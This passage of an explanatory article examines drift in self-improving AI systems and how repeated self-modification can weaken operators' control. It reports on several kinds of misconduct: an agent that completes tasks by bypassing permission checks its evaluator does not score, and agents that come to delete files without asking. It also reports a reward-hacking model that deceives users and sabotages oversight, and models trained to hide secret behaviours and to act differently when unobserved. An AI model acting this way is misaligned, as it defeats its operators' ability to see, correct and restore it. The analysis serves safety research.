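# Drift in self-improving AI systems: how repeated self-modification can end in loss of control

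## How an AI system changes itself, cycle by cycle

Self-modification is a lasting change that an AI system makes, or helps to make, to its own memory, tools, code, training procedure or weights (the numbers inside a trained model that determine its behaviour). Researchers call the process recursive self-improvement when each version of a system helps to produce the next and the changes extend to the methods used to improve it. Milder forms of self-modification are already routine. Agents keep notes for later sessions, language models train on text that earlier models wrote, and AI companies use their current models to build the next ones. Drift is an unintended change, accumulated over many rounds of modification, in a property that the people responsible for a system care about. Whether drift could leave those people unable to correct or stop the system is disputed, and much of the dispute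 is about what happens within a single round.

### One round of a coding agent

Suppose the owners of a coding agent, a program that fixes bugs in software, have set it to improve itself overnight. The agent consists of a language model and a scaffold, which is made up of the standing prompt, notes from earlier jobs, a set of tools, and the code that gives the model tasks and runs the commands it returns. The agent starts from a log of the day's work, during which it lost a lot of time looking for the right test file to run. The model uses the log to draft a change: a twenty-line script that finds the tests for any source file, and a line in the prompt about when to use it. The agent then attempts the same hundred practice bugs twice, first without the script and then with it, and fixes 61 the first time and 66 the second. Its owners' rule is to keep any change that raises the score, so the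 agent adds the script to its code, and every later session starts with it. If the score had fallen, the agent would have deleted the script and started the next round from its previous version.

That is one cycle, a round in which someone or something proposes changes, tests them, and keeps or discards each one. The updater is the procedure that produces the proposals, and it may be a person, a program or a mixture. The evaluator is the set of tests or judges that determines which proposals are kept. In this example, as is common, the same language model does the repair work and drafts the changes to itself. The rule keeps the script even though a gain of five repairs in a hundred could be luck.

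### The general form

Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, a survey of how safety properties fare under repeated updates, give a notation that covers this agent and most other self-modifying systems. They write the lasting state of the system at cycle $t$ as

$$S_t = (B_t, A_t, \theta_t)$$

Here $B_t$ is the computational substrate, the hardware and basic execution machinery on which everything else runs. $A_t$ is the agent's lasting artifacts, which include memory $M_t$, skills $K_t$, tools $T_t$, workflows $W_t$, and anything else the agent stores. The weights are $\theta_t$. In the overnight example, $T_t$ gained a script and the prompt gained a line, while $B_t$ and $\theta_t$ did not change.

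Three more things act on the state. The environment $E_t$ supplies experience, of which the portion used in this round is $X_t$ (the day's log). The updater is $U_t$ and the evaluator is $J_t$. One cycle then has three steps:

$$\mathcal{D}_t \sim Q_{U_t}(\cdot \mid S_t, X_t)$$

$$\Delta_t^{\star} \sim \mathrm{Select}_{J_t}(\mathcal{D}_t)$$

$$S_{t+1} = F_S(S_t, \Delta_t^{\star})$$

In the first line, the updater proposes a set of candidate changes, $\mathcal{D}_t$, drawn from the probability distribution $Q_{U_t}$, which depends on the current state and the available experience. The sign $\sim$ means "drawn from". Because the draw is random, the same updater run twice on the same log may propose different scripts. In the second line, the evaluator picks one candidate, $\Delta_t^{\star}$. This step is also random, since test scores vary from run to run. The third line is the rule for committing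 a change, where $F_S$ takes the old state and the accepted change and returns the new state. Committing a script means copying a file, while committing a change to the weights means running training or adding a set of numerical differences. If no candidate passes, the state stays the same.

These equations don't require an accepted change to be an improvement, and Gong and colleagues state that they assume no gain in capability or safety. The evaluator selects for whatever it measures. In their example, a coding agent completes a task by bypassing a permission check. An evaluator that scores completed tasks but doesn't check permissions will accept that repair, both now and the next time.

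The subscripts on $U_t$ and $J_t$ show that the updater and the evaluator can differ from one cycle to the next, and in some systems the accepted changes are to these parts. A record of $S_t$ alone then leaves out something that shapes every later version, so Gong and colleagues want changes to the updater and evaluator tracked along with the rest of the configuration. Even when both stay fixed, each cycle still depends on the one before it, because the new state does the next day's work, that work fills the next log, and the next candidates come from that log.

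### Persistence, scope and closure

Gong and colleagues sort self-modifying systems along three dimensions. *Persistence* is how long a change's effect lasts, from a single episode to all later versions. *Mutable scope* is what the system may change: an output, a stored artifact, the weights, the evaluator or the update procedure. *Loop closure* is how much of the cycle runs without outside intervention, including choosing tasks, providing feedback, and proposing, selecting and committing changes.

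Persistence is the easiest of these to underestimate. Gong and colleagues compare two agents that find the same way around a permission check. One gives an unsafe response and retains nothing. The other stores the trick as a reusable skill, earns a high score with it and uses it in later jobs. A model trained on records of those jobs may learn the shortcut too.

The table places four kinds of system on the three dimensions. The entries describe typical arrangements, and individual systems vary.

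| System | How long a change lasts | What may change | What runs without people |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot that revises one answer | Until the conversation ends | The answer | Drafting, criticism and revision |
| An agent with lasting memory | Across sessions, until someone or something deletes the entry | Notes, skills, stored workflows | Writing and retrieving notes; people usually supply the tasks |
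| A model that trains on its own outputs | For the life of that version and of models derived from it | The weights | Generating the data and often scoring it; people usually start the training run and decide on release |
| An agent that rewrites its own code | In every later version that keeps the code | Prompts, tools, workflows, sometimes the improvement procedure | Often the whole cycle, on tests that people chose |

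A single scale from "less" to "more" self-improving would be misleading, because the chatbot's loop can run with nobody watching, yet its change is lost when the conversation closes. Gong and colleagues call this local improvement. They distinguish it from persistent system adaptation, which carries updates into later interactions and describes the second and third rows. Some systems in the third row go further than the table suggests. In self-rewarding training, the model's own judgements of its outputs feed into the updates, so changing $\theta_t$ also changes $J_t$.

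Gong and colleagues reserve their last category, recursive development, for systems that modify how they generate, evaluate or admit future updates. Whether an agent that rewrites its own code qualifies depends on whether the new code changes how later updates come about. That question arises for the agent in A Self-Improving Coding Agent, which revised the code that coordinates its work and reportedly scored better on benchmarks, and for the Darwin Gödel Machine, which edits its own code and keeps variants to build on.

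### The operator and control

The operator is the person or organisation responsible for a system and entitled to correct it. Control is the operator's ability to see what the system does, correct it, stop it and restore an earlier version. To see what the system does, the operator needs access to the candidates and the accepted changes, in a form that a person can follow. To correct the system, the operator must be able to commit a change that the updater never proposed or the evaluator would have rejected. Stopping the system means halting the loop, and restoring it means returning to an earlier $S_t$, which must have been saved.

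Control can weaken while the operator's formal authority stays intact. The longer changes persist, the more important it is to be able to undo them, because faults no longer disappear on their own. An updater with wide scope may be able to alter the operator's own tools, such as the logs or the access rules in the substrate. Closing the loop removes the points where a person would have looked at a change before it took effect. An operator can trade these properties off against one another. For example, a fully closed loop confined to a disposable copy of an agent, with the weights frozen and every version saved, may be easier to control than a slow process in which people approve each change without understanding it.

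### Where the idea comes from

The British statistician I. J. Good set out the basic argument in 1965. He reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity would design better machines than people can, and those machines would design still better ones. He called this an "intelligence explosion", and was optimistic about it only if the machine was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Around 2000, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, made the idea more concrete with "seed AI", a program of modest initial ability designed to understand and rewrite its own source code. Theorists then asked whether such an agent could preserve its objectives while modifying its own policies, utilities or code.

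Good's machine and Yudkowsky's program do their redesigning alone. In an AI company today, the updater is a mixture of staff and agents, which is one reason people often mean different things by "recursive self-improvement". OpenAI defines it as the process by which AI accelerates the development of future AI systems. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote of "AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI" (quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). Both definitions require only that AI take part in the cycle, and both companies already meet them to some degree. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* uses the term much more strictly, for a system that designs and develops its own successor with no human intervention, which is complete closure on the dimensions above.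 No company claims to have such a system. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay whose author works at OpenAI but speaks for himself, proposes separating "weak" from "strong" recursion, and locates the danger in AI that controls the development of its successors with little or no practical human oversight.

### How far the loop is closed now

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude had written over 80% of the code merged into the company's shared codebase in May. The share of code Claude writes is weak evidence of who directs the work, so Anthropic published a measure of that in September. By this measure, reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026), Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude still worked under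 human supervision when "leading", and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The company has also warned that misalignment could compound as models build their successors.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) announced that the company had its "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, the research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. A person had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

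OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, estimates how often agents completed tasks on their own. Between March and October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success also varied widely by type of work, from 79% for monitoring a training run to 35% for launching one and 25% for tasks that called for code to run and serve finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that agents often need close supervision, because work that looks complete can contain mistakes that take a person substantial effort to correct.

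A Russian news account of the same report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), has two details that bear on loop closure. Agents succeeded in only 29% of tasks that involved building environments for training and evaluating models, which is work on the evaluator's side of the cycle. OpenAI's specialists credited people with most of the key ideas behind its recent models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, although some pre-training specialists had developed solutions jointly with Codex, the company's coding agent.

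Of the three steps, agents now do much of the proposing, while people still do most of the selecting and committing. OpenAI's staff judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. It is less clear how closely they can check the agents' work. By mid-October, more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four agents at once, and over a tenth at least sixteen. A person running sixteen agents can still reject any change but is unlikely to read every change.

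The companies reported all of these figures themselves. Each chose what to count and used AI for some of the grading. OpenAI, which calls its measurements preliminary, used an agent to classify whether tasks had succeeded. It also cautions that researchers may have delegated a different mix of tasks as the models improved, so the 23% and 46% success rates may not cover comparable tasks.

In November 2026, METR, an outside nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, published the results of about eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and staff. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. According to The Indian Express, the supporting benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that METR's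 overall range was 1.3 to 3 times, and that its best guess was that about 80% of the speed-up came from Anthropic's use of its own AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It also found that AI could not yet autonomously make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

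This is an independent judgement about company data, and outsiders can check little of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it was withholding information that could speed up other developers. Sceptics cited by Hyperdimensional complained of a lack of empirical rigour, or pointed out that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing even faster than its models' capabilities. The survey figures warrant even more caution. Users of Anthropic's best internal model estimated that they were around twelve times as productive as they would be without AI, while measured progress had only doubled. Either people overrate the help they get, or much of the extra work does not lead to better models, and probably both are true.

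Anthropic has a policy threshold for this kind of acceleration. According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), the company crosses it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and automated research is a plausible cause. In a filing ahead of its stock-market listing, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" this definition. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the models Anthropic had in mid-July. METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from those models were low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold by then.

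## What drift is, and what it is not

Drift concerns unintended changes that accumulate over many cycles in properties the operator cares about, such as honesty or readiness to accept correction. To detect these changes, the operator needs a fixed reference to measure against. METR's findings at Anthropic are about how fast AI models are gaining abilities that their developers want, which is a different matter.

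### The parts of the definition

Suppose the owners of the coding agent described earlier want it to ask before it deletes a file. They save its first version and a hundred test jobs that involve a deletion, and find that this version asks in 98 of them. After sixty nights of self-improvement, the agent asks in 71. It has drifted from what its owners wanted, although none of the changes it kept had any obvious connection with permissions.

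Gong and colleagues supply notation for the measurement. They write $r_j(S; J, E)$ for the risk that evaluator $J$ measures, for safety property $j$, when system $S$ runs in environment $E$. To judge an update, they compare the versions before and after it under a reference evaluator $J^{\star}$ and environment $E^{\star}$ that stay the same. For drift up to cycle $t$, the saved first version takes the place of the preceding one:

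$$D_{j,t} = r_j(S_t; J^{\star}, E^{\star}) - r_j(S_0; J^{\star}, E^{\star})$$

In the example, the risk is the share of jobs in which the agent deletes without asking. It rose from 0.02 to 0.29, so $D$ is 0.27. The measure has to be a rate because an agent that takes on ten times as many jobs will delete more files without permission even if it hasn't changed. Gong and colleagues warn against confusing that kind of increase with drift.

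Drift has to be defined relative to a property that someone cares about. Otherwise any change would count, including a new habit of naming variables. General measures of change run into this problem. *SAHOO* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) introduces a "Goal Drift Index" that combines differences in meaning, vocabulary, format and statistical distribution between a model's current answers and its first ones. In the experiments, a small open model, Qwen3-8B, revised its answers to 189 coding, mathematics and factual tasks over up to twenty cycles. Its coding score rose by 18.3%, while the index for code averaged 0.32, below an alarm threshold of 0.44. But correcting a wrong answer also changes it, so some of what the index registers is improvement. Sahoo and colleagues used human labels of drift to set the weights and the threshold, but only on a small calibration set. Their cycles also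 change less than the coding agent's do. As they describe it, each cycle gives the model a new prompt based on its last answer, which is closer to a chatbot revising a draft than to a system that changes permanently.

They are right to measure every version against the initial model, because short-term swings can hide a long-term trend when each version is compared only with the one before it. The coding agent's owners would have the same trouble if they compared each night only with the night before. They would see one job lost on some nights and none on others, which could easily be luck. The test jobs have to stay fixed too. If the owners switch to harder jobs in the second month, they can't tell whether the agent or the jobs caused the fall.

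Drift is measured from a reference, which may itself be faulty. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that their detectors may miss a fundamental fault already present in the baseline. An agent that asked in 40 of 100 jobs on the first night, and still asks in 40, has a serious fault but has not drifted.

If the same fall from 98 to 71 happened in a single night, it would be the result of a bad update, not drift. The cause might be a new script that deletes files by itself, which the owners could find and remove. With drift, the 27 lost cases come from dozens of changes, most of them useful, so the owners can't fix the problem by removing any one of them.

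Finally, the owners might have decided that temporary files were not worth a question and rewarded the agent for not asking about them. The fall would then be their policy, but only if they intended the total fall. Owners can approve sixty changes, each for a good reason, without approving their combined effect.

### Scatter and direction

Some changes push a property up about as often as down. If the agent shortens its standing prompt every few nights, one wording may lead it to ask slightly more often and the next slightly less. Such errors can still move the agent some way from its first version, because nothing corrects them, but several copies started from that version would change in different directions.

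Drift has a direction when something in the cycle favours one kind of change. For example, an agent that asks fewer questions finishes more jobs because it spends less time waiting for answers. If the rule is to keep changes that get more jobs done, it will tend to keep those that reduce questions, and most copies would end up asking less. Either a gap in what the evaluator measures or a bias in the updater's proposals is enough to cause this, even if the agent doesn't aim at it. Gong and colleagues use "intent drift" for successive updates that shift an agent's priorities away from its intended goals or constraints. Their example is a research agent that comes to favour publishable findings over independent replication.

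Restoring the system's first version removes scattered errors, which take a while to build up again, but directed drift starts again the next night because the rule that favoured it is still in place.

It is hard to say whether Sahoo and colleagues observed scatter or a shift in a common direction. Their index rose over the cycles on 68 tasks and stayed flat or fell on 121, with a slight rise on average. This spread looks more like scatter. However, the index measures only distance from the first answer, and two answers equally far from it may have changed in opposite ways, so the index cannot show which occurred.

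Random changes can also accumulate in one direction when some are easier to make than to undo. If a random edit removes the code that makes a system request permission, later random edits are unlikely to restore it. A similar effect contributes to model collapse, in which models trained on their own outputs lose the rarer kinds of text.

### Changes that resemble drift

Engineers who run machine-learning systems mostly use "drift" for a change in the data that a fixed model receives. *Frouros* (2022), a paper on a software library for detecting such changes, notes that there has been little consensus on the terms. It factors the joint distribution of inputs $X$ and correct answers $y$ as $P(X,y) = P(y \mid X)\,P(X)$. In data drift, the mix of inputs $P(X)$ changes, while in concept drift, the relation $P(y \mid X)$ changes, so that the same input now has a different correct answer.

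For example, in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted alerts from the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns staff that a patient may be developing sepsis, before and after COVID-19 arrived. Between the third week before a health system's first COVID-19 case and the third week after it, the share of patients who set off an alert each day rose from 9% to 21%. Total alerts rose by 43%, although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. The University of Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020 after nurses complained. Hospitals had cancelled elective surgery and the remaining patients were sicker, which may explain the higher share. Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy, so the model may have been right more often than the nurses thought.

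In other cases, accuracy does fall. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* took a sepsis model trained on intensive-care patients from 2008–2010 and tested it on patients from 2017–2019. Compared with its results on the earlier patients, the model missed one more of the 11 sepsis cases in every hundred patients and raised seven more false alarms among the other 89.

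In these examples the world changed while the model stayed the same. An operator can usually tell a change in the data from a change in the model by running the saved version on today's inputs and today's version on the old ones. The distinction is less clear when a model changes the world it is measured in. *Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed* (2022) shows that introducing a predictor into a decision can change the relation between inputs and outcomes. If a self-modifying system then learns from those outcomes, the shift in the data becomes a cause of drift.

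Further training can also destroy skills that a model already had, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. A company might train a general model on a large archive of contracts and find that it has become worse at arithmetic. Gong and colleagues note that losing a capability does not necessarily break a safety constraint. However, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, note that later training may also overwrite safety behaviour and partly return the model to patterns from pre-training, its first long training on general text. A single round of forgetting is an ordinary training fault, but a system that retrains itself every week could drift as small losses add up over many rounds.

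An agent's behaviour may also change during long use while its weights stay fixed. *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) describes a financial agent whose reports gradually move from stressing risks to stressing opportunities, without being told to. Rath takes the first 20 interactions as the baseline and scores later behaviour on twelve measures, including choice of tools, agreement between agents and length of output. In a simulation with no real agents, detectable change appears after a median of 73 interactions, and agents that have changed a lot succeed at 50.6% of tasks, against 87.3% for stable ones. These figures follow from the model's assumptions and are not evidence of how often real agents drift.

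An agent's behaviour can change during a session because of the text that builds up in its context, the material it works from. One of Rath's proposed remedies is to clear that context and start again from the original prompts. If this restores the old behaviour, no lasting part of the system has changed, however often the behaviour shifts. But if the agent has saved notes that bring the new behaviour back in the next session, it has modified itself, and the change can accumulate as drift.

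### One bad round, and faults that were there already

A single round of training can affect a model's behavior far beyond the subject of the training. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behavior also behaves badly on unrelated questions. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on sets of wrong answers in fields such as health, law and car maintenance. When a user then asked for quick ways to make money, the version trained on wrong car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones. Wang and colleagues also let a model exploit flaws in the scoring of real coding tasks, which is closer to what a coding agent might learn by itself. That model did not become broadly misaligned,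 but it deceived users and sabotaged oversight more often.

One round may be enough because the pattern is already in the model. Wang and colleagues found an internal feature that corresponds to a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it suppressed the misbehaviour in the retrained versions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) found a comparable structure in a smaller model before any bad training. Narrow training made 27.7% of that model's judged answers broadly misaligned, and blocking the structure throughout training reduced this to zero.

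It is less clear how readily ordinary data triggers the effect. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, report that human-written web documents did not reliably cause it, while artificial question-and-answer pairs based on the same content did. But Zhang and colleagues got broad misalignment from human answers on a chemistry forum. Even the highest-rated answers caused it, although the lowest-rated did more harm. The question-and-answer form may be the common factor in the two results. The harm from good answers suggests that forgetting plays a part, but it probably isn't the only cause, since all seven of the retrained models that Zhang and colleagues tested on 320 questions about harm scored differently from the pre-trained model.

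Emergent misalignment appears as a jump after one update, and it can be easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues used about 200 harmless examples to remove it from a model trained on insecure code. Gong and colleagues therefore say that such results do not by themselves establish drift across updates. A self-modifying system could still undergo such a jump, at its twelfth update, for example. Its owners would find the change by comparing that version with the previous one, as long as they tested more than coding.

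Concealed goals are harder to distinguish from drift because the operator may discover them late. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of an open model, each to play a fictional assistant with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country, and then to resist admitting it. An automated investigator with ordinary chat access identified the behaviour in 35.5% of its attempts, and in 58.0% with the best tool tested.

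If one of these models were the first version of a self-improving system, comparing later versions with it would give $D = 0$ as long as the hidden behaviour stayed the same. An operator who first noticed the behaviour at the fortieth cycle might blame the forty cycles. The operator can check by running the new test on the saved first version, since, as Gong and colleagues note, a newly discovered failure may have existed all along. This check can mislead if the behaviour appears only when the system has an opportunity or believes nobody is watching. A later version with wider access may then act on a goal that the first version also had but never showed.

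### Hard cases

The first version of a chat model might refuse to explain how to kill a frozen computer program because it reacts to the word "kill", while later versions explain it. If the operator's tests wrongly list this request as harmful, the compliance rate, which is the share of harmful requests that a model answers instead of refusing, goes up. The operator can correct the list and score the versions again, which changes the reference version's scores but not the version itself. The compliance rate is then flat, and the model has improved at a different property, answering harmless requests. If nobody intended that improvement, it is still drift, though welcome. The definition covers change in either direction, and whether a change does harm is a separate judgement.

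This solution is risky because a judge who has become too lenient will also call correct refusals mistaken. It seems safest to leave the relabelling to people who look at the requests without knowing which version gave which answer.

A system might also replace its tools, prompts, code and eventually its weights until no original part is left, yet behave exactly as before. Whether it is still the same system doesn't matter for drift, because the definition compares properties and does not require any part to survive. It does matter which properties "behaves exactly as before" covers. Gong and colleagues describe an automated repair to a chip design that passes its functional tests but weakens an access control. The operator also cares about being able to correct and restore the system, and replacing parts can damage that ability without visibly changing the system's work. For example, the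 staff may be unable to read the new code, or a monitor tuned to the old weights may no longer work on the new ones.

The most difficult case is when the operator's own standards change along with the system. Suppose a company starts by requiring a person to approve every change an AI agent makes to its customer database. The agent makes few mistakes, approval becomes a formality, and after a year the managers consider the rule excessive. They are content with each version when they approve it, and by their current standard nothing has gone wrong.

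The system has drifted from the standard its managers wrote down at the start, but the old standard wasn't necessarily better. The managers may have relaxed it because of a year of good results, which is a legitimate reason, or because they got used to clicking "approve", which isn't, and they may have trouble telling which. They can at least make the change openly by comparing the current system with the original standard, deciding whether to accept the whole difference, and recording a new reference if they do. They can make this comparison only because they wrote the original standard down.

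### Gandhi and the pill

Scott Alexander's *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* (2012) has a thought experiment about an agent in this position. Someone offers Gandhi a million dollars to take a pill that would turn him into an unstoppable murderer. He refuses because, as a pacifist, he doesn't want the deaths that would follow. The next offer is a million dollars for a pill that would make him only 1% less reluctant to murder. With 99% of his reluctance left he would hardly be dangerous, and the money could save lives, so he accepts, and then he gets the same offer again.

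Perhaps the original Gandhi would stop at five pills, because he is sure that at 95% he would still act as a pacifist. But the Gandhi at 95% decides whether to take the sixth, and he cares a little less about pacifism, so he would be comfortable at 90%.

Let $g_n = 100 - n$ be Gandhi's reluctance after $n$ pills, as a percentage of the original, and suppose that each Gandhi will tolerate a loss of five points. If the loss counts from the original, he takes a pill only when

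$$g_{n+1} \geq g_0 - 5$$

and he stops after five pills. If each Gandhi counts from himself, the condition is

$$g_{n+1} \geq g_n - 5$$

Each pill removes one point of reluctance, so the condition always holds. After a hundred pills he has a hundred million dollars and no reluctance left. He never makes an error by the standard he holds at the time, but each pill changes the standard he uses to judge the next one.

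The argument depends on the essay's supposition that Gandhi judges each pill by how much it would change him from who he is at that point. A Gandhi who foresaw the whole sequence could count the later pills as a consequence of the first and refuse it. The essay describes this refusal as odd, since he would be turning down a million dollars to avoid a change that may make no practical difference. It recommends a fence instead, where Gandhi gives his most valuable possessions to a friend, with instructions to destroy them if he takes a sixth pill, and then takes five. This works because the friend has taken no pills and a Gandhi at 95% still wants to keep his possessions.

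A system that trains on its own scores is in Gandhi's position, unlike one with an outside judge. The operator resembles the friend, and can hold the hundredth version to the standard set for the first. The operator can also restore an earlier version, which nobody in the story can do.

The operator is worse off than Gandhi in one respect. Gandhi knows that each pill takes exactly 1%, while the operator has to find out by testing, and a hundred test jobs can't reliably distinguish an agent that asks 98 times from one that asks 97 times. Gandhi accepts each step because he doesn't mind it, but an operator whose standard stays the same may accept each step because it is too small to detect, and will notice the loss only by comparing the current version with the first. The operator's standard may also change. Alexander expects real slippery slopes to resemble the pills when each change to the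 rules also changes people's opinion of how the rules should change.

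## Judging each change and judging the whole path

The coding agent's owners could test each night's change, find nothing wrong, and still end up after sixty nights with an agent that asks permission in 71 test jobs instead of 98. What they can learn depends on what they compare. Gong and colleagues distinguish four things an operator can judge: a state, an accepted update, a trajectory and a lineage.

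### Four things to judge

A *state* is the whole system at one cycle, including its weights, tools and memory. A test of the sixtieth version shows that it asks in 71 of 100 jobs, which may be all the owners need to decide whether to run it tomorrow. The test doesn't show whether any earlier version did better.

An *accepted update* is the change between one state and the next. Gong and colleagues measure its effect on safety property $j$ as

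$$\Delta r^{\star}_{j,t} = r_j(S_{t+1}; J^{\star}, E^{\star}) - r_j(S_t; J^{\star}, E^{\star})$$

A positive value means the measured risk went up. As in the measure of drift, the evaluator and environment stay fixed, because a stricter judge would assign a higher risk to an unchanged system. Even a clear increase doesn't prove that the update caused it. To find the cause, Gong and colleagues would start two copies from the same version, freeze one channel of change in one copy (by turning off its memory, for example), and compare the two some cycles later.

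A *trajectory* is the sequence of versions over many cycles. With a fixed evaluator, the drift $D_{j,t}$ defined earlier is the sum of the updates:

$$D_{j,t} = \sum_{i=0}^{t-1} \Delta r^{\star}_{j,i}$$

Every intermediate version appears in this sum once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the first and last remain. If measurements were perfect, an operator could judge each update separately and still find the total change by adding up the results. In practice, measurements are noisy, and an operator who checks only whether each update is small enough to accept never adds them up.

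Comparing only the start and end of a trajectory can also miss failures in between. An agent that asks in 98 jobs on the first night and 98 on the last may have asked in only 40 during the third week, when it deleted somebody's files. Gong and colleagues suggest recording the peak risk, the time to the first failure, how long unsafe behaviour lasted and how long recovery took. They also want the operator to keep testing after a repair, because some failures come back.

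A *lineage* is everything derived from a given version. If the agent adopted a faulty script on the twelfth night, its owners may have since copied the script to other agents or trained a new model on records of the jobs that used it. Restoring the agent's eleventh version does not fix those other agents or the new model. Gong and colleagues would draw the lineage as a graph, with an arrow for each act of copying, merging or training, and count how many descendants show the fault and how many steps away they are. The graph shows only where the fault could have spread. Two descendants may have the same fault because both were trained on the same bad public data, so the owners still have to test each descendant and cannot count an untested one as clean.

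### The self-torturer

Owners who accept any change that makes no noticeable difference are following a rule that philosophers have studied for decades. In *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, Quinn (1990) imagined a man attached to a device that passes electric current through his body. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes the case, the device has settings from 0 to 1,000. The man can't feel the difference between any two neighbouring settings, but the pain at high settings is excruciating. Once a week he may try out all the settings, then goes back to his own and decides whether to move up by one. Each move earns him $10,000, but he can never permanently return to a lower setting.

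He prefers setting 1 to setting 0, because he feels the same and is $10,000 richer. For the same reason he prefers 2 to 1, and so on up to 1,000. But he also prefers 0 to 1,000, since he doesn't want to live in agony even for ten million dollars. His preferences form a loop, and if he follows them one pair at a time, he ends up at a setting he finds completely unacceptable.

Unlike Gandhi, the self-torturer wants the same things throughout. The trouble is that he can't tell any two neighbouring settings apart, but he can tell setting 0 from setting 1,000. He can therefore correctly report "no noticeable difference" after each of the thousand steps and still end up with a noticeable change overall.

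Philosophers disagree about what he should do. Budolfson (2024), in *Rationality, Choice Theory, Self-Torture, and Coherence*, sets out a reply on behalf of standard choice theory, which doesn't allow preferences to form a loop. Suppose each unit of current does the man equal harm, while each further $10,000 is worth a little less to him than the one before. Early moves are then worth making but late ones aren't, so the best setting is somewhere in between. Every move past that setting leaves him worse off, even though he can't feel the difference. Economists use the same reasoning to find the best level of pollution when each extra unit does harm too slight to notice.

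This reply doesn't resolve one form of the puzzle, in which the man is at the best setting and is offered only one more move. It seems reasonable for him to take $10,000 in exchange for a change he can't feel, even if he knows he'll be slightly worse off overall. The philosopher Chrisoula Andreou concludes that he can rationally prefer the next setting every time, but that he also needs a principle that ranks categories of outcome and forbids him to end up in a terrible one when a good one is available. Tenenbaum and Raffman's *Vague Projects* (2012) finds that all the solutions it examines have drawbacks, such as giving up very intuitive assumptions about which preferences are acceptable.

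An operator doesn't need to settle that dispute, because neither side thinks that comparing neighbouring settings is enough. White (2015), in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, treats the puzzle as an especially clear example of a common situation, in which repeated acts do significant harm although no single act does. Budolfson adds that nobody at setting 0 can say where the best setting is, because nobody there has lived with the pain or the money, so a plan to stop at setting 15 is a guess. The owners of a self-improving agent are in much the same position on the first night, although, unlike the self-torturer, they can return to an earlier version and can make their comparisons finer by running more tests. Every week the self-torturer can also compare his present setting with 0, and he would feel that difference long before it became unbearable. His rule ignores this comparison, and owners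 often neglect the equivalent comparison with their first version.

### How small losses add up

Suppose that each cycle destroys 1% of what is left of some property. After $n$ cycles the fraction left is $0.99^n$, and

$$0.99^{50} \approx 0.605$$

so about 60% remains after 50 cycles. Half is gone after 69 cycles, and 37% remains after 100.

The same kind of multiplication applies to rare, serious errors. Suppose an operator wants at most a 1% chance that any of a million changes introduces such an error, and that each change has the same independent chance $p$ of doing so. Then

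$$1 - (1-p)^{1{,}000{,}000} \leq 0.01 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \leq 1.005 \times 10^{-8}$$

or about one in a hundred million. (Ten thousand agents that each keep one change a night would make a million changes in 100 days.) Testing alone can't establish a rate that low, since it would take about 300 million trials without an error to be 95% confident of it.

A rate of one in a hundred million is low enough even if the errors aren't independent, because the chance of at least one error can't exceed the sum of the separate chances. But it may be stricter than necessary, because errors can come in clusters, as when a single bad library causes errors in a thousand changes. A higher average rate can then still leave a 99% chance of no error. The calculation also treats every error as permanent. An operator who catches and reverses 99 errors in 100 before they do harm can tolerate a rate a hundred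 times higher.

Losses don't always go the same way. If each step has an average size $\mu$ and a random scatter $\sigma$ around it, and the steps are independent, then after $n$ steps

$$\text{expected change} = n\mu, \qquad \text{typical scatter} = \sigma\sqrt{n}$$

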